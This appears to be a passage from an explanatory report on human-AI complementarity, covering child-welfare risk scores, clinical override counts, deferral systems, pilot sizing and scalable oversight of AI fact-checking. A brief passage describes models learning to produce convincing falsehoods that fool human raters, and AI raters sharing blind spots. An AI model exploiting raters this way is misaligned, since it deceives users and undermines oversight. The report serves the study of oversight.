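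Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), and also observed and interviewed 13 of its staff. They watched a caseworker handle a report that received the maximum score of 20 because of the family's long history with public services. The child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in an investigation. In another case, a caseworker recommended an investigation despite a middling score of 11, because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, serious dental problems and earlier truancy.

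They estimated that investigating every case that scored 15 or more would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The gap in the workers' actual decisions was 9 points. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) revised these figures to 17.9 and 7.1 points after the county supplied better data. In the same data, the gap before the program existed was 7.8 points. The workers therefore avoided most of the disparity that the program would have produced alone, but using it changed the disparity in their own decisions very little. A smaller gap is not necessarily better, since one group of children may be in greater need.

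The evidence on accuracy is less clear. In the original analysis, the program alone was right for 51.0% of children, and the workers with the program were right for 46.5%. With the better data, the figures were 48.4% for the program alone and 50.4% for the workers with the program. Stapleton and colleagues could not say which was more accurate. The outcomes they used, such as whether the county later removed a child from home, also depend partly on whether anyone investigated. And the workers were trying to judge present danger as well as those later events.

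The best evidence that social workers can achieve complementarity comes from a randomised trial in Colorado. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied teams of about five social workers who decided which families to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 reports in the trial, the teams could consult a risk score. Children in the families covered by those reports had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall with or without the score.

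The teams' discussion notes suggest that the score made them pay more attention to things it did not cover, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. The gains were largest for complicated reports. Grimon and Mills could not test the algorithm alone, for legal and practical reasons, but estimated that it would probably have done worse than the teams that used it. That estimate depends on their statistical assumptions, whereas the trial directly measured the benefit over unaided teams.

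Professionals don't always use a score, however. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings in another Colorado county that covered 207 reports, some of which had a score. They found only two decisions that caseworkers changed because of a score. Caseworkers mostly ignored middling scores. When a score differed from their own view, they explained that the algorithm relied too heavily on the past and had too little information about the present. This may often have been true, but it also gave them a ready reason to reject correct scores.

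How workers respond may also depend on when they learned the job. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that the decisions of less experienced workers followed the tool's scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. If the ability to notice a faulty score comes from having worked without scores, an agency could lose that ability as its senior staff leave. Even a test on real child-protection workers might then need repeating with their replacements.

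### Does the type of participant matter on average?

In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant in how well pairings did, compared with either people alone or the better partner working alone. This seems to count against the concerns above, and a researcher might conclude that it is fine to use crowdworkers instead of doctors.

However, their result compares different studies, which usually gave different people different tasks. Doctors might judge X-rays in one study while crowdworkers name birds in another. To know whether crowdworkers can stand in for doctors, a researcher needs to compare both groups on the same X-rays, because doing equally well with an AI on different tasks doesn't show that they would do equally well on the same one.

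Differences on particular tasks can also cancel out in an average. Suppose two tasks produce these differences between the pair's score and the better partner's:

| | Experts with AI | Crowdworkers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Task where experts have private information | +4 | −4 |
| Task where experts know nothing extra and distrust a good AI | −6 | +2 |
| Average | −1 | −1 |

The averages are identical, but using crowdworkers would give the wrong answer on both tasks. The second row is plausible. In the tutoring study described earlier, crowdworkers did slightly better than trained tutors, partly because the tutors more often rejected GPT-4's correct advice.

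Finding no significant difference is also weak evidence that none exists. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that some of the factors they examined matter only in combination, but they had too few studies to detect this. For example, expertise might matter more on some tasks than on others.

Their finding does fit the earlier evidence that hiring people with credentials will not by itself make a pairing succeed.

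### When crowdworkers are the right participants

For some tasks, any attentive adult has the relevant skill. Most people can recognise a boat or an oven in a distorted photograph, and the participants who named birds in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment could tell similar woodpeckers apart without an AI. Crowdworkers are a reasonable choice for studying how people combine what they see in such images with an AI's answers. Identifying a rare bird from a faint difference in plumage takes practice, so crowdworkers would be a poor choice for studying that task.

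Crowdworkers can also be suitable when a tool is for the public. Bean and colleagues, for example, studied lay people seeking medical guidance from language models. Doctors would have been the wrong participants because they know which symptoms to mention and can recognise an implausible answer. Someone worried about a headache may leave out the most important detail, and an experimenter needs to see whether the model asks for it.

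Even then, the participants have to resemble the expected users. Crowdworkers are used to computers and to following written instructions. If a health service's patients are mostly elderly, or often speak another language at home, it should recruit some of them as participants.

### Crowdworkers who use AI secretly

Participants who are supposed to work alone can paste the question into a chatbot. Paying them by the task encourages this, because faster answers mean a higher hourly wage. If participants do this, the researcher has no true measure of how people perform without AI.

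Suppose that people working alone would be right on 60% of cases, and that they would score 74% with the AI under study. If 30% of the supposedly unaided group secretly copy a chatbot that is right on 80%, the group will score

(0.7 × 60) + (0.3 × 80) = 66%

The AI's benefit will appear to be 8 points instead of 14. Crowdworker studies tend to exaggerate how much an AI helps, and secret use pushes the estimate in the opposite direction, but a researcher can't count on two errors of unknown size to cancel out.

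When participants copy answers from the AI under study, their errors also look more like the AI's. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 of 100 cases, and participants who answer on their own are right on 8 of those 20. If 30% of participants copy the AI, the group's average falls to 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, and the researcher would underestimate what people could add. If they copy a different AI, the average could instead be too high, because the researcher would credit people with correct answers that came from the other AI.

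Ordinary attention checks offer little protection against participants who copy their answers from a chatbot. Lin and colleagues excluded the 29% of their participants who failed at least one of two attention checks, which was a sensible precaution in 2020. A current chatbot would usually pass such checks, so they might remove an honest participant who was distracted and keep one who copied every answer.

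Secret AI use probably varies with the task, the pay and the tools available, so researchers should measure it in their own experiments. They can ask participants after the task whether they used AI, promising that the answer won't affect their pay, and they can record when people paste text or leave the page. Neither method catches someone who uses a phone and denies it. A stronger check is to have some participants do the same task under supervision. If they score much lower than those at home, secret AI use is one likely reason, although supervision can also make people nervous. Professionals can use chatbots secretly too, so the same precautions apply to them.

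### Choosing participants for a test

The first step is to decide who will use the system and what that person will know. For example, a test of a child-protection system should include recordings or full notes of calls and let screeners look up a family's history, as they would at work. It should also include the irrelevant material they normally have to sort through.

Before using crowdworkers for an expert task, researchers can run a small test. They can give a few dozen cases to both professionals and crowdworkers, some without the AI and then others with it. Similar unaided scores are not enough, because the two groups may be right on different cases. The researchers should also compare how often each group corrects the AI's mistakes and how often it replaces the AI's right answers with wrong ones. If these rates differ, the larger experiment needs professionals. A small test can't prove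 that the groups are interchangeable, but it can reveal a large difference before anyone spends money on the wrong sample.

Researchers also have to score answers in a way that matches the job. If judges weigh a defendant's youth or a bank wants to keep a long-standing customer, a test that rewards only accurate predictions will give a wrong measure of how well both the professionals and anyone standing in for them perform. Participants should receive feedback only if people doing the job get it, or if the organisation plans to introduce it.

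Testing with crowdworkers first can still save experts' time. It can show that a button is confusing or that people misread a probability, and designers can fix such problems before they recruit any doctors.

An organisation reading someone else's study can start by checking the participants' unaided score. If a supplier reports that its system raised accuracy from 60% to 78%, but the buyer's staff already get 80% right, the buyer can infer almost nothing from the 18-point gain about how much the system would help them.

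## Will the pair use the strengths it has?

A well-chosen person and a suitable AI can still perform worse than they could if they settle their disagreements badly. An organisation can find where a pair goes wrong by counting how often each partner overrides the other and how often the override is right.

### Counting overrides

When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, the final answer sides with one and overrides the other. If the pair never departs from an answer that both partners gave, two equations follow:

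pair's score − AI's score = person's correct overrides − person's mistaken overrides

pair's score − person's score = AI's correct overrides − AI's mistaken overrides

The pair therefore beats both partners exactly when each side's correct overrides outnumber its mistaken ones. Campagner and colleagues call these conditions Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction. If the AI is better than the person, only Human Correction needs checking, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person.

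The two equations follow from arithmetic, so they hold for every pair that keeps any answer the person and the AI agree on, whether or not the pair meets the conditions. They can't forecast a result, because nobody can count the overrides until people have worked with the AI. They are useful for finding out why a pair succeeded or failed.

Real pairs sometimes abandon a shared answer. Allowing for this adds a term to the right side of both equations, equal to the number of shared mistakes the pair corrected minus the number of shared right answers it changed to wrong ones.

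### Two clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues apply their conditions to seven medical datasets. In each, clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. In one study, radiologists classified knee injuries on MRI scans. In another, medical professionals rated the activity of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, from endoscopy videos. Both studies used a simulated AI.

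| First answers | Final answer | Knee MRI | Ulcerative colitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right | Right | 46 | 174 |
| Only the AI right | Wrong | 238 | 345 |
| Only the clinician right | Right | 202 | 494 |
| Only the clinician right | Wrong | 21 | 141 |
| Both right | Right | 947 | 2,933 |
| Both right | Wrong | 11 | 15 |
| Both wrong | Right | 1 | 52 |
| Both wrong | Wrong | 82 | 182 |
| Total | | 1,548 | 4,336 |

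In the MRI study, the clinicians were right on 76.3% of the readings and the AI on 80.2%. Only the clinician was right on 223 readings, so the potential gain over the AI was 14.4 points. The clinicians correctly overrode the AI on 202 of these readings but mistakenly overrode it on 238 others, a net loss of 36. They lost another 10 by changing answers they had shared with the AI. The pair finished 46 readings, or 3.0 points, below the AI.

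In the colitis study, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, at 82.6% against 80.0%. Only the AI was right on 519 readings, so the potential gain was 12.0 points. The AI overrode the clinicians correctly 174 times and mistakenly 141 times, for a net gain of 33 readings. Departures from answers the two had shared gained 52 readings and lost 15, adding another 37. The pair therefore gained 70 readings over the clinicians alone, or 1.6 points.

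More than half of that gain came from cases where the AI had given the clinician no reason to change. Some clinicians may have noticed something on a second look. The study had no group that looked twice without an AI, so part of the improvement might have happened anyway.

### Too much reliance or too little?

Pairs did better than either partner alone in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was the better partner and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. They warn that users can rely too much on the AI, and suggest ways of slowing people down so that they think for themselves.

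Their counts point to a different problem, which is that clinicians often rejected correct advice. In the MRI study, clinicians kept their own wrong answer in 238 of the 284 cases where only the AI was right. They followed a wrong AI in only 21 of the 223 cases where only they were right. Across all four failures, clinicians rejected correct advice in 59% to 84% of the cases where only the AI was right, and gave up their own correct answer in 9% to 15% of the cases where only they were right.

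These clinicians overrode the AI too often. If the radiologists in the MRI study had accepted 92 of the 284 corrections instead of 46, and done everything else the same, they would have matched the AI. Measures that made them more sceptical of the AI could have lowered their score further.

All seven studies asked clinicians to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, so the data can't establish how people behave when they see the AI's answer first. Campagner and colleagues recommend this as one of the measures against over-reliance, but it may have made the clinicians cling to their first answers.

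### Radiologists who moved towards the AI without improving

A larger experiment shows what people do with an AI's probabilities. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The 140 radiologists Yu and colleagues studied came from the same experiment.

The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference answers, so "accuracy" here means agreement with their combined opinion.

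The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, however, cut their average error by 4%. An ideal combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have been more accurate than the AI alone.

Radiologists' average performance hid both gains and losses. They improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a patient did not have a condition, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain.

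Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people revise their estimates. It uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)<sup>b</sup> × (radiologist's own odds)<sup>d</sup>

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output is if the patient has the condition than if they don't. If someone combined the evidence perfectly, b and d would both equal 1. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

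For example, suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI adds independent evidence that should multiply those odds by 9. The odds should become 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. With the fitted weights, the radiologist would reach only 34%.

Giving the AI's prediction too little weight would not by itself make a radiologist's decisions worse. The radiologist would still move in the right direction, but not far enough to get the full benefit. The harm came from a second mistake, which was to treat the prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

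Ignoring this overlap can push an estimate the wrong way. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 60%, while the AI, which has examined the same shadow, puts it at 40%. The radiologist should probably lower the estimate, because the AI rated the same evidence as weaker. The fitted model would instead raise it to about 69%, because it counts the AI's 40% as strong support compared with the usual 10%.

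Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. AI assistance increased errors in those readings and reduced them in the quarter of readings where the model predicted that radiologists would move the right way without going too far.

### The case for dividing up the cases

If people combine the evidence badly, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to calculate, from the AI's prediction in each case, whether the decision should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at about $10 per patient and tried a range of costs for a missed diagnosis.

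For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Dividing the cases to minimise diagnostic losses would have led to fewer costly errors than having radiologists work alone, and saved about $4.90 of their time per patient.

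This advice would be different for perfect users, who would do best seeing the AI's prediction in every case where they took part. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that a person who correctly accounts for the information they have in common with the AI always adds something to what the AI provides.

Changing the AI is another option. Moehring, speaking to Wharton Human AI Research, suggested that a slightly weaker AI may help a team more if it learns from information the person doesn't already have, because the person then has less shared information to count twice.

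The recommended division is a calculation, and nobody in the experiment worked under it. Radiologists who knew that the AI was handling the easy cases might read the rest differently. The AI dates from 2019 and used only X-rays, so the shares would differ for a newer system that can process a patient's notes.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Even a perfectly rational person may be unable to benefit from an AI of unknown quality. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers someone who knows how accurate their own forecasts are and can compare them with the AI's, but doesn't know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. For instance, a scientist could ask a language model about a thousand possible experiments in an afternoon, but could run only a few of them to check its answers.

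They look for a way of using the AI that can't do worse than ignoring it, however good or bad it turns out to be within a plausible range, and that does better in at least one case. Their baseline is the person alone, so despite the paper's title the results concern augmentation. For numerical forecasts with normally distributed errors, such a rule exists if

γ < δ × (1 − R²)

Here δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, γ is the highest plausible covariance between the AI's errors and the person's, and R² is the share of the variation in the truth that the person's own forecasts explain.

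Suppose δ is 0.5. Then γ must be below 0.3 if the person's forecasts explain 40% of the variation, and below 0.1 if they explain 80%. A good forecaster can therefore safely use an unfamiliar AI only if its errors have little in common with the forecaster's own. If the errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any δ above zero is enough.

Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. The correlation between their errors was 0.22 on the results of 43 social-science experiments and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The 0.96 may be unreliable, because people and models both had average squared errors of about 0.5 on ForecastBench, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. Something unusual about the sample may have made both wrong in the same way.

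They also tried instructions meant to make the model think differently from people. Only one combination of instructions and task produced a negative correlation (−0.34), which was telling the model to be contrarian about the social-science experiments. In that case, the combined forecasts had about 6% less squared error than the best use of people's forecasts alone.

The difficulty comes from not knowing how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth, and data can remove it. In the same model, someone who knows this relationship can benefit from any new information in the forecasts, even if the AI's errors resemble their own. By testing the AI on cases with known outcomes, people can therefore learn both how well it scores and how much weight its answers deserve.

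### Learning to defer

Agarwal and colleagues started with an existing AI and then chose who should decide. An organisation can instead train the AI to make that choice, which is called learning to defer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced this method in *Predict Responsibly* as an improvement on systems that hand a case to a person whenever their predictions are uncertain, regardless of whether the person will do any better.

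For example, a program may be bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Passing those cases to a doctor makes sense only if the doctor is better at them. If the doctor is even worse, the program should answer even when its confidence is low.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, divide the system into a classifier, which answers the question, and a rejector, which decides who answers. Training aims to minimise the errors of the whole system:

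system error = share of cases the AI keeps and gets wrong + share it defers and the person gets wrong

The best possible rejector defers when

P(person is right | case) ≥ P(AI's most likely answer is right | case)

Suppose an AI is 70% sure about one scan and 90% sure about another. If the doctor is right on 60% of scans like the first and 95% of scans like the second, the AI should answer the first and leave the second to the doctor. A rule based only on the AI's confidence would do the opposite. The designer can also take the doctor's time into account, so that the system defers only when the expected improvement justifies using that time.

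Training both parts together can help when the AI can't be good at everything. If the person handles one group of patients perfectly, a simple classifier should concentrate on the others, even if that lowers its overall accuracy. The number of errors is hard to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag minimise a smoother measure instead and prove that doing so leads to the same ideal rule.

### What deferral assumes about people

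Madras and colleagues model the person as a "fixed, unknown black-box". Their system learns from a record of people's decisions and assumes they will keep deciding the same way. But a person's accuracy can change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning.

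Mou and colleagues propose a system that tracks how often the person has recently been right and defers to them less when they seem to be tiring. In tests with simulated experts, it did better than ordinary deferral. A workplace could use it only if someone checks the person's answers soon after they give them, which rules out much of cancer screening.

People may also decide differently because the AI has deferred. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 clinicians who treated written cases of acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. For one group, the researchers hid the AI's wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model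 defers to you".

| For conditions the AI got wrong or would defer | Treatment decisions correct | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Clinicians missed more treatments when the AI deferred than when they worked without AI. They may have taken a deferral to mean that the AI had found nothing, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also have contributed.

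What people are told when the AI defers to them can also affect their accuracy. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an experiment with conservation data, people became more accurate when they learned that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. A designer therefore has to test the message as well as the rule for deferring.

### Running a pilot

An organisation can run a pilot to measure both potential and realised gain before it commits. It should first settle the measure of success, the version of the AI and the smallest gain that would justify the cost.

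In the first stage, staff and the AI answer the same past cases independently. The organisation uses each partner's score and the overlap in their errors to work out the potential. If the potential is only one point, no way of choosing between their answers can produce a two-point gain, and the organisation can stop. Otherwise, it can use the same answers to set a rule for merging them or deferring to one partner.

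The second stage tests the working pair on fresh cases, which nobody has used to choose the staff, adjust the AI or set the rule. Staff should use the real interface, with the information and time they would have at work. The organisation then compares the pair with three baselines on the same cases:

- the staff alone
- the AI alone
- a fixed rule that merges their independent answers

The third baseline can reveal that the two partners would do better if neither saw the other's answer.

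The easiest way to get the staff's unaided answers is to ask for a first answer, show them the AI's and ask again. But a first answer can influence the second, and reconsidering may improve an answer even without the AI's help. So this method suits an organisation that plans to have staff answer both before and after seeing the AI's answer permanently.

Otherwise, each person can judge some cases alone and others with the AI, in random order, while a colleague does the reverse. The same person can also judge a case twice after a long enough gap. In one part of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues left at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. Radiologists' assessments moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. However, the radiologists got faster with practice, which is a good reason to randomise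 the order.

### How many cases does a pilot need?

When the pair and a baseline judge the same cases, only the cases where one is right and the other wrong can separate them. Let c be the share of such cases and g the gain that the organisation wants to detect. The number of cases needed is roughly

n = 7.85 × (c − g²) / g²

The constant gives an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a real gain of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

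Suppose the pair corrects 6% of a baseline's answers and turns another 4% from right to wrong. The outcome changes in 10% of cases and the gain is 2 percentage points, so n = 7.85 × 0.0996 / 0.0004, or about 1,950 cases.

| Outcomes that change | Cases to detect a 2-point gain | Cases to detect a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,950 | 310 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 620 |
| 30% | 5,880 | 930 |

The right row depends on whether the pair is compared with the staff alone or the AI alone. In the colitis study, the pair's outcome differed from the clinicians' own in 9% of readings. In the MRI study, the pair's outcome differed from the AI's in 29%. People mostly keep their own answers, so a comparison with the AI will often take more cases than a comparison with the staff.

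The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but some staff benefit from an AI more than others, so the changes in outcome for one person's cases tend to be similar. Suppose each person judges 39 cases, and the changes for any two of them have a correlation of 0.02. The required number of cases rises by a factor of 1 + 38 × 0.02 = 1.76, from 1,950 to about 3,430, which means 88 people instead of 50. Having several people judge each patient creates a similar problem, because judgments of the same patient are also correlated. Agarwal and colleagues allowed for both kinds of correlation when they calculated their margins of error.

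Few organisations can run a pilot this large, but a smaller one can still rule out big effects. With 300 cases and 10% of outcomes changing, the margin of error is about 3.6 points either way. That is enough to detect a system that makes results much worse, or to reject a supplier's promise of a ten-point improvement, but not to distinguish a 2-point gain from no gain.

### Can simulated users replace a pilot?

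Independent answers are much cheaper to collect than joint decisions, so it is tempting to calculate what a pair would do. A very simple model of users comes from the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, where people adopted correct advice in 34% of disagreements and kept their own correct answer in 80%. Applying those two rates to the first answers in Campagner and colleagues' seven studies, and assuming that pairs keep every shared answer, gives these forecasts:

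| Study | Better partner alone | Predicted gain over the better partner | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | AI | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | AI | −5.7 | −3.6 |
| Spinal X-rays | Clinicians | +2.1 | +9.4 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | AI | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | AI | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Clinicians | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | Clinicians | +0.6 | +3.4 |

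In all seven studies, the forecast correctly predicts whether pairing helps. But so does the simpler rule that a pair succeeds when the person is the better partner, so the studies don't show that the calculation improves on that rule. In four studies, the forecast was wrong about the size of the gain by more than 2 points. An organisation that needs to know whether a gain will cover its costs could not rely on such a forecast.

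More detailed models also predict the size of the effect poorly. Agarwal and colleagues' model of how radiologists revise their estimates correctly identified the groups of readings in which AI assistance would help or harm. But in the group that benefited, it predicted an average reduction in error of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the actual reduction was 0.095, even though the researchers had fitted the model to data from the same radiologists.

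A model of people's behaviour can carry over to new users to some extent. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), a model fitted in one experiment predicted 73% of people's behaviour in a later one. The errors in the other 27% matter less if they are random and cancel out, but a small consistent bias could hide a two-point gain. In the same paper, an AI designed around a model of its users' beliefs worked better with real people than the other designs did, though the researchers could only establish this by running the experiment.

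Simulations are least reliable when the new arrangement changes how people behave. A simulation of deferral based on Jabbour and colleagues' records of unaided decisions would have predicted that clinicians would miss 31% of needed treatments, but with deferral they missed 42%. A language model used to simulate clinicians would also need to be checked against real ones.

Simulation is still a good way to decide what to pilot. If a design fails even when the simulated users follow the AI exactly when they should, there is no point in testing it on staff. If several designs look promising across a range of plausible user habits, the organisation can try the best two or three with real people.

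A pilot can mislead, because people who know they are taking part in a test may check the AI more carefully than they will a year later. Gérard Cachon, a Wharton professor who took part in the same discussion as Moehring, argued that a more accurate AI makes this decline in checking worse, since staff learn that careful checking rarely finds anything. An organisation can watch for the decline after deployment by asking staff to judge a small random sample of cases before they see the AI's answer, and repeating the count of overrides.

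## Can people add anything when the AI is already more accurate?

A person who works with a more accurate AI usually ends up less accurate than the AI alone. But an AI that is better on average can still be worse than people on some cases. If an organisation can identify those cases in advance, it can give them to people and leave the rest to the AI.

Companies that build AI systems have a particular reason to want people to add something even when the AI is more accurate, because they use human judgement to train and test their models. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the highly rated ones. Raters who can't tell false statements from true ones will sometimes give high ratings to convincing falsehoods, and the model will learn to produce more of them.

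As models take on harder work, their answers become harder for people to judge. A developer can use a second AI as the rater, but Xu and colleagues warn that it may share blind spots with the system it is checking. Someone also has to check how well the AI rater performs. Research on using AI to help people judge AI is called scalable oversight, or amplified oversight.

### Checking what a chatbot wrote

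Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical claim might be that certain nutrients fertilise algae. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the correct answer.

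The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained to check facts. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict, so 0.62 means that 62% of those runs agreed.

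The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The human raters were 475 crowdworkers with no special training in fact-checking. They could search the web, and were right 75.1% of the time individually. Each sentence had about five ratings, and the majority vote was right on 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for this vote, which is still below the AI's score.)

People did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. The researchers therefore tried confidence-based delegation, in which the AI decides when its confidence is above a threshold and people decide the rest. With a threshold of 0.62, people received 280 sentences:

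| | 280 sentences with low AI confidence | Other 1,638 sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.5% | 92.4% | 87.7% |
| People, majority vote | 71.3% | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| Confidence-based delegation | 71.3% | 92.4% | 89.3% |

The middle column follows from the other two. The improvement over the AI alone is

gain = share of cases given to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

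Here people judged 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 percentage points more accurate on them than the AI. This raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, or about 30 more correct verdicts. The developer would need human ratings for only about one sentence in seven.

A rule like this doesn't account for how well people will do on the cases it sends them, a weakness that learning to defer was meant to fix. The rule worked in this study because the sentences that were hard for the AI were only somewhat harder than the others for people.

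### Why evidence helped more than verdicts

The researchers next asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences on which it had low confidence. It was less accurate than people on those sentences, but its searches could still turn up something useful, even when its conclusion was wrong.

Jain and colleagues compared ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The results for three of the groups, on the 280 low-confidence sentences, were as follows:

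| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is not in the paper but follows from the other figures in its row. These are individual scores, so they are lower than those of a majority vote.

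Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning benefited most when it was right, but they also accepted many of its mistakes. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the harm nearly cancelled the benefit. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations had to reach their own conclusions. They gained 8 points when the AI was right and lost nothing when it was wrong.

The quotations were word for word from real web pages, and some were probably correct even when the AI had misread them. For example, the AI might find a page with the correct year of a battle but overlook that the sentence it is checking gives a different year. A rater who reads the quotation may notice the mistake, but seeing "accurate" above it may keep the rater from looking.

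Adding a confidence score did not stop raters from over-relying on the AI. Raters who saw a verdict with its confidence did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, even though the scores were fairly well calibrated. A score of 60% means the AI may well be wrong, but it doesn't help a rater judge whether the AI is wrong about a particular sentence. Warnings that the AI could be mistaken, which all the assisted groups received, did not prevent over-reliance either.

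Two other kinds of help seem to have made little difference. Raters who saw search results without selected quotations were about as accurate as they would have been without them, at 68.7%. Raters who saw the AI argue both for and against each sentence scored 64.9%. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

Offering raters more money for accuracy didn't stop them from relying too much on the AI. In a further test, they could double their hourly pay by being right at least 80% of the time. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

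Showing quotations alone was the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. This evidence is promising but not conclusive, because if none of the nine had any real effect, a result this strong would still turn up by chance in up to about one such study in five.

To find out what this help would add to delegation, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people judged the same 280 sentences without the help.

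### When the raters had more practice

Practice may explain part of the extra two points. The researchers collected the unaided ratings first, and people from earlier rounds could join the round with quotations. A later round gives a fairer comparison because all its groups worked during the same period.

By then, individual raters working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The researchers attribute this to experience with their own and similar tasks, although it is also possible that better raters were more likely to come back. The table shows the accuracy of delegation with majority votes, always using the threshold of 0.62:

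| What raters of the low-confidence sentences saw | Earlier rounds | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | – | 89.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdicts and confidence | – | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest assistance lowered individual raters' accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, from 74.1% without help to 70.0%. The two columns are not strictly comparable because each sentence had fewer ratings in the later round, which makes the vote less reliable.

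A likely explanation is that practised raters had become better at finding evidence themselves, so the AI's searches helped them less, while a wrong verdict could still mislead them. Researchers who reanalysed earlier experiments thought human learning was a promising way to improve pairings. Here, learning improved the final result a little but also removed the benefit of the assistance. An organisation that tests an assistant on new staff may need to test it again once they know the job.

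Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity is a "moving target". In their experiment, people improved while the AI stayed the same, but in most workplaces the AI will change too.

### What a fresh test would add

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it was among those that gave the highest accuracy on the same 1,918 sentences. They acknowledge that the gain is likely to be smaller on new sentences, since the lead of the best of many thresholds is usually due partly to chance.

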